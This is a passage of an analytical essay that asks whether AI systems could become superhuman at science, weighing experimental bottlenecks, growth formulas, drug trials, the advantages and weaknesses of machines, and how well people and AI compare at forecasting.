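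Such laboratories are still limited. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can automate "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that these laboratories are expensive and that automation can't make cells grow or chemicals react faster. A robot can work at night and cut the delays between steps, but it can't shorten a two-week incubation.

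Running experiments side by side avoids some of this waiting. Biologists can already switch off thousands of genes in a single dish, a different one in each cell, and see which cells survive. This works well when the experiments don't depend on one another. If each depends on the result of the last, a laboratory can save time only by preparing for every possible result.

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of cell culture, each lasting two weeks, and each round has two possible outcomes that determine the next experiment. Running one experiment at a time would take 20 weeks. The laboratory could do three rounds at once by running the first experiment, both possible second ones and all four possible third ones, seven in total. The project would then take eight weeks and 22 experiments. Doing all ten rounds at once would take only two weeks but 1,023 experiments, and many experiments can't be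 prepared like this because they need material from the previous round. More equipment can shorten a project, but each further reduction in time requires many more experiments than the last. A good thinker would help by predicting which experiments weren't worth preparing.

### A century of progress in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested asking how much additional intelligence adds when other things are scarce, as an economist would ask about additional labour or land. He listed five things that limit its value: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems (such as chaotic ones), rules and habits that people won't change, and the laws of physics. He thought greater intelligence would, over time, make it possible to get round many of these limits, for example through new tests in a dish that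 replace tests on animals.

Amodei expected powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years' progress in biology within five to ten years, about ten times the usual pace. He argued that much of past progress came from a few discoveries, often by the same few people, and that many could have been made much earlier. His example was CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after first seeing signs of it. But biologists spent many of those years doing experiments to find out what CRISPR did, so the delay wasn't only due to a lack of ideas.

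MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure for technology as a whole, using a standard formula from economics:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent of 0.75 allows for duplicated work, and the 2.4, from Bloom and his co-authors, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *A* doubles, the same research effort produces only about a fifth of the percentage growth in technology.

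A century of progress in a decade means ten times the usual growth rate. To reach that rate immediately, research effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep up as ideas got harder:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In the paper's cautious scenario, research effort by AI grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold over the decade. That is far more than the argument requires, and the paper's formula gives more than 300 years of progress.

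The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. To include experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse make research effort proportional to thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3, because about 70% of research spending goes on labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, then by the same method thinking must increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. They round this up to 10,000-fold, which is a thousand times less than the increase in the cautious scenario.

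The choice of formula affects the result more than any of the numbers do. Their formula has no ceiling, so a thousandfold increase in thinking raises research effort 126-fold with the same equipment. The saturating formula, with the same weights, gives only a 3.3-fold increase. We can't tell from the 70% figure which formula is right, because it describes laboratories with roughly today's mix of people and equipment, and nobody has observed a thousandfold increase in thinking with the same equipment.

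MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that if new researchers run out of things to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments, progress might grow only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down. They expect people, and later robots, to build and run far more experiments, which would raise the limit on progress in any of these formulas.

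Their estimate is also an average across all technology. They point out that it could come true with no progress in medicine or particle physics if other fields moved fast enough. We therefore can't infer much from it about any particular science.

### A drug trial

In an industry analysis of 2011 to 2020, about 8% of drugs that entered human trials reached the US market, and the successful ones took ten and a half years on average. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, which describes faster work on early drug design, attributes many of the remaining delays more to policy and operations than to scientific ability.

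Better thinking could still make trials much smaller. A rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

16 × (natural variation between patients ÷ effect of the drug)²

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. A drug whose effect is a fifth as large as the natural variation between patients needs about 400 patients in each group, while one that works twice as well needs about 100. Choosing drugs that are more likely to succeed would also help. If half of the drugs entering trials succeeded instead of 8%, the same trials would produce about six times as many medicines, though each might take just as long.

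Safety testing is harder to speed up. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need to see no cases in about 3,000 patients, however skilled the drug's designer. A trial of whether patients survive for five years has to last five years, unless something measurable earlier predicts survival. HIV researchers found such a measure in the 1990s, when they showed that the amount of virus in the blood predicted who would become ill. Trials could then last months instead of years. Finding the measure took both insight and years of following patients.

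### A particle accelerator

Particle physics best supports the objection. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN had approved in 1994. Amodei accepts that particle physicists are already very ingenious and mainly lack data, and that greater intelligence might therefore help them mostly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Under the plan CERN published in 2025, the collider's proposed 91-kilometre successor would start operating in the late 2040s.

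Even so, physicists keep learning to do more with the same collisions. In 2019 the collider's two largest teams expected to measure the strength of the Higgs particle's interaction with itself to within about 50% by the end of the collider's planned life. By 2025 they expected to get within 30% from the same amount of data, mainly because of better analysis. Uncertainty from chance falls with the square root of the number of collisions, so getting the same improvement from more collisions alone would take nearly three times as many.

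Thinking might also make accelerators smaller. In 2019 physicists in Berkeley used a laser to accelerate electrons through 20 centimetres of plasma to an energy that electrons would need about half a kilometre of Stanford's three-kilometre accelerator to reach. The beams aren't yet good enough for a collider, but better designs might solve that problem. Somebody would still have to build the machine and collect the data.

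### A search for a new material

DeBardeleben describes a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The laboratory picks six to make, but the instrument schedule has room to measure only two. Even if the agents proposed 10 million compositions, the schedule would still allow only two measurements.

Even if an instrument has time to measure only two materials, AI systems might choose much better ones. If each measured material has a 5% chance of success, two measurements produce 0.1 successes on average. If better simulations raise the chance to 50%, the average is one, ten times as many from the same instrument. Perfect selection would double that, and any further gain would need more instrument time. Robots could provide some of it, since many materials are easier to make in bulk than cells are to grow.

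Reproducing an extreme environment may be the slowest part of an experiment. Steel for a fusion reactor has to withstand years of bombardment by high-energy neutrons, and no existing facility can fully reproduce those conditions. Researchers can do comparable damage within days using beams of heavier particles, but these barely penetrate the surface and don't affect the metal in quite the same way. An AI system that could predict the differences well enough could replace a test lasting years with one lasting days, though researchers would still need some neutron data to check its predictions.

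## Whether having many advantages makes the conclusion safe

Bensinger's sixth premise is that machines have so many separate advantages over human scientists that it hardly matters if most of them come to nothing. This reasoning works only if the advantages don't all fail for the same reason, and a slow instrument could limit them all. If the instrument has time for only two samples, an AI has to wait for it even if it thinks faster, has an enormous memory and runs as a thousand copies.

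### Five chances to succeed

In the MIRI essay, Bensinger argues that machines need only one sufficient advantage to surpass humans. To stay at about human level, they would have to hit a "narrow target" and remain there while every advantage failed.

Suppose there are five advantages, each with an even chance of being enough, and the chances are independent, like coin tosses. The chance that at least one is enough is

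1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

Now suppose all five also need one shared condition, which has a 60% chance of holding. The result falls to

0.6 × 97% ≈ 58%

The table repeats the calculation with other figures, all of them invented.

| Chance that each advantage is enough | No shared condition | Shared condition 90% likely | Shared condition 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 61% | 40% |
| 50% | 97% | 87% | 58% |
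| 80% | 99.97% | 90% | 60% |

Extra advantages can never raise the probability that machines become superhuman above the probability of the shared condition. In the 58% case, machines fail to become superhuman 42% of the time, and failure of the shared condition accounts for 40 of those 42 points. Adding a sixth advantage, or refuting one of the five, therefore hardly changes the result.

A shared condition also means that if one advantage isn't enough, the others are less likely to be. In the same example, each advantage has a 30% chance of being enough. If speed isn't enough, a likely explanation is that the shared condition is false, so the chance that copying will be enough drops to 21%. If the advantages were independent, that chance would stay at 30%.

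Kelly uses the opposite method to make superhuman AI look unlikely. He lists five assumptions behind it, including that AI is getting smarter exponentially, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that it can then solve most of our problems. If each were independent and 80% likely, the chance of all five being true would be only 33%. But a machine could outdo human scientists without improving exponentially or having unlimited intelligence, so some of Kelly's conditions are unnecessary. Bensinger's list has a different flaw, which is that it leaves out some necessary conditions. The length of either list is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI could be superhuman at science.

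### What every advantage depends on

All the advantages assume a machine that already has general scientific ability. Bensinger's argument explicitly starts from STEM-level AGI. A footnote in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives a practical test, which is whether the technology can match smart people in one hard science across all the work they do in it. As of December 2026, no system clearly passes. In mathematics, AI finds proofs better than people do, but people still choose most of the problems. General-purpose language models do meet part of the condition, since they can do original work at the frontier of a hard science, which was far from obvious in 2023.

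The advantages also matter only if thinking is what limits the science. This is true of pure mathematics and largely false of particle physics, with most fields somewhere in between. Because both conditions must hold, someone who gives each an independent 70% chance in cell biology can give the conclusion at most a 49% chance, however many advantages machines have. In mathematics, both conditions now look much closer to certain.

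Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on another obstacle that would affect every advantage. Bengio thought AI research might hit "a kind of wall" because problems become exponentially harder. Extra speed, copies and memory would all achieve little against that kind of difficulty. Bengio thought human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers might then end up about as smart as people, only with faster access to knowledge.

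Animals with larger brains than ours are ambiguous evidence. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2014 that an elephant's cerebral cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only about a third as many neurons. But in the same year, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that pilot whales have almost twice as many cortical neurons as people. Whales also lack hands and writing, so it is hard to tell how much their thinking holds them back.

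The results of 2026 are better evidence. Machines have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so if mathematics has such a limit, it isn't at the human level. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some fields have a limit but says there is no reason to put it at human level. People have often assumed that the current champion was the best possible, until someone better came along. This doesn't prove that machines can go far beyond us in every science, but anyone who expects a limit at human level needs a reason.

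### Drawbacks that the lists leave out

Lists of machines' advantages leave out their weaknesses. Language models, for example, often invent an answer when they don't know one. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guessed on questions they couldn't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

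Suppose a chemist asks a model 100 questions and it knows the answers to 60. If it invents answers to 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 invented answers, and 28% of all the answers it gives are wrong. If it invents answers to only 4% of them, it gives one or two, and fewer than 3% are wrong. Lean would catch an invented step in a proof, but a chemist might spend weeks on an invented melting point. The large gap between models on sale at the same time suggests that this fault depends on how developers train them and isn't inherent to software.

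Models also need far more data than people do. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. This could be a serious handicap in sciences where data is scarce. The AI Futures Project notes that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, while self-driving cars took decades. It expects data efficiency to improve along with AI's other abilities and sees no reason why improvement should stop at the human level, which is a reasonable forecast but still uncertain.

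The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of a boy's kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested then did substantially worse. The article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The models in the experiment are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the weakness is shrinking.

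Energy use looks like an even bigger handicap, but copying can more than make up for it. On chips that do 10^12 operations per joule, a training run of 10^27 operations takes 10^15 joules, or about 280 million kilowatt-hours. A scientist's brain running on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, so training the model takes over 50,000 times as much energy. But the developer trains the model only once. If it then runs 580,000 copies, each copy's share of the training energy is about 480 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of what the brain uses. Real chips seldom run at full speed, which might double or triple the total, but each copy's share would still be smaller than the brain's.

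### Advantages that help without being enough

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI was obviously going to surpass them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction, which he has since withdrawn. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for difficult cases. The models gave the clinic an advantage at one part of the job, but that wasn't enough to replace the people who did the rest.

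Bensinger could reply that he only claims an advantage is enough for a machine that already reasons about science as well as people do. That claim is very plausible, because a system that equalled a good mathematician at everything and worked 30 times as fast would achieve more. But real systems became very fast and gained enormous memories long before they could match scientists at everything else. For these systems, an advantage may therefore help without being enough.

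### People with AI against AI alone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who also have AI. In a 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that human ability comes more from mastering tools than from biology, so better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. They also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events. They think people are already close to the limit there because much of what happens depends on chance.

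*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's position is close to being true by definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI. But the history of chess shows that comparing AI alone with people using AI can still be informative. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted contests in which a person and a computer played as a team. In one 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. For years, the best teams were stronger than the best programs. According to *AI is not normal technology*, the human stopped adding anything in about 2013. That date is rough and comes from a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, but it implies that people remained useful for about 16 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

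Some simple statistics explain why a partner can be valuable at first and useless later. Suppose an AI and a scientist each estimate how much a drug will shrink a tumour, and their mistakes are unrelated and don't lean in either direction. If the AI's average squared error is *a* and the scientist's is *b*, the best weighted average of their estimates has an error of

*a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

When the scientist and the AI are equally accurate, combining their estimates halves the error. When the scientist's error is four times the AI's, combining them reduces the AI's error by only a fifth, and when it is 100 times as large, by about 1%. These gains also depend on weighting the estimates correctly. If the scientist's error is four times the AI's, a simple average of the two estimates has 25% more error than the AI's estimate alone.

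People do seem to give the wrong weights to their own judgment and the AI's. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and lose when the AI was. In a study by Ethan Goh and colleagues that year, doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4's help and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the unaided doctors. These experiments used older models and people with little practice using them, so the right training might help a lot. The Riemann proof came from a partnership between Claude and a brilliant mathematician, who had months to learn what Claude was good at.

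Researchers have tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction most directly on ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well people and AI systems predict future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model it had tested and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone.

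By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, Cassi AI's, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. None of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten that price, so copying it would produce a very good score.

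AI has done less well on the forecasting site Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, by about 11 points in the first and 20 in the last. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 AI was approaching the accuracy of the site's whole crowd but still far behind the professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, though only narrowly on ForecastBench. None of these tests compares the best AI with superforecasters who can use it, the combination that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends.

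Forecasting elections may also be unusually favourable to people, because chance plays a large part. At predicting protein structures, AI has already beaten scientists who had computers. *AI is not normal technology* puts the scientists' accuracy before AlphaFold at about 40%, and AlphaFold's at about 90%.

### An argument made by people who believe it

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, explained in 2023 why he distrusted confident predictions of disaster from AI. Several of his reasons also apply to the argument about science. He isn't convinced that the case for disaster is a set of alternatives, any one of which would be enough. When writers break such predictions into steps, they tend to get lower probabilities. Defenders answer that listing steps biases the result downwards. Sempere thinks they should also allow for the possibility that the predictions do depend on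 those steps.

He also distrusts long arguments built from imprecise concepts. His example is a tax on land values, which in theory can't distort anyone's decisions because nobody can produce more or less land. But the tax requires estimating what the land would be worth without its buildings, and errors in that estimate can distort decisions. "General scientific ability" and "enough" are at least as vague as "land value", and a small change in what either means could make the argument fail.

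Sempere also worries that a small, clever community has spent years developing the case for dangerous AI, while people who found it silly mostly moved on to other things. A colleague of his compares this with religion, where full-time defenders of a faith far outnumber full-time opponents and have an answer ready for every common objection. Winning most of the debates is therefore weak evidence that a view is true, though the colleague notes that the imbalance doesn't make the view false, since defenders of evolution also had ready answers to creationists.

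Sempere therefore separates the probability an argument gives from the probability a person should believe. Suppose the argument gives 97%, but there is a 20% chance that something is wrong with it, in which case the odds are even. The overall probability is

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 88%

Bensinger discusses a similar worry in the MIRI essay, that one unnoticed mistake could be affecting many arguments at once. He is sympathetic, but replies that the central case is simple enough to fit in a tweet and that many different paths lead to disaster. The first reply is fair, because a short argument has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed, but the second is weaker, because the same mistake could affect every path.

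Sempere says he could change his mind by seeing whose way of thinking best predicts AI progress. Some evidence now comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both badly underestimated AI at mathematics. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

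This is only one question, but it shows that forecasters with excellent records can be far too sceptical about AI. The theorems of 2026 also don't depend on who is good at debating. Companies choose which results to announce, which is another selection effect, but a proof that passes Lean is valid whoever announces it.

### How safe each version of the claim is

The claim that superhuman AI science is possible is about as safe as a claim about future technology can be, and it doesn't depend on a long list of advantages. Superhuman performance is already possible in one scientific job, finding proofs. Anyone who denies that it is possible in other kinds of scientific reasoning would have to explain why human ability is the limit there but not in mathematics.

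Having many advantages most strongly supports the claim that superhuman science is likely once machines match human scientists, because a machine then only has to be slightly better than people, and any of several advantages could make it so. In fields where thinking is the bottleneck, Bensinger's reasoning seems sound, and a figure above 90% is defensible. In fields where researchers mostly wait for data, a machine could still be a better scientist than any person, but whether it would produce much more science depends on the shared condition.

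The third version is that machines will overtake scientists almost immediately and by a vast margin. An advantage large enough to beat people may be far too small to beat them by that much. If each of five advantages has a 20% chance of being large enough, and the shared condition is 60% likely, the probability of a vast lead in the table is 40%. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also quotes, expects "intelligence" to consist of many separate mental modules, with no single place to improve them all. If he is right, progress should be uneven.

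Bensinger made this strongest claim in April 2023, so it can be compared with what has happened since. It looks impressive in mathematics, where AI went from gold-medal standard in a contest for school students to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. This resembles the sudden progress in Go he had described. The systems were general-purpose, as he expected, though he had been unsure whether language models would ever match smart people at science. But he also thought that AI able to match smart people across one hard science would by default generalise to all of them, and nothing comparable has yet happened in biology or chemistry. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. Some of the delay in biology may only reflect how long experiments take, so that delay is weaker evidence against him than the agents' failures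 in computer-based work.

On a strict reading, his prediction remains untested, because nobody has clearly built a STEM-level AGI. But this reading makes the prediction much less informative. If a machine counts as STEM-level only once its weakest scientific skill has reached human level, its other skills will probably be far ahead by then, and it will surpass people "immediately" almost by definition, even though it could have taken decades to reach that level.

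Since 2023, AI systems have overtaken the best human scientists at some research tasks while remaining unreliable at others, and people have had several years to learn to work with these systems.
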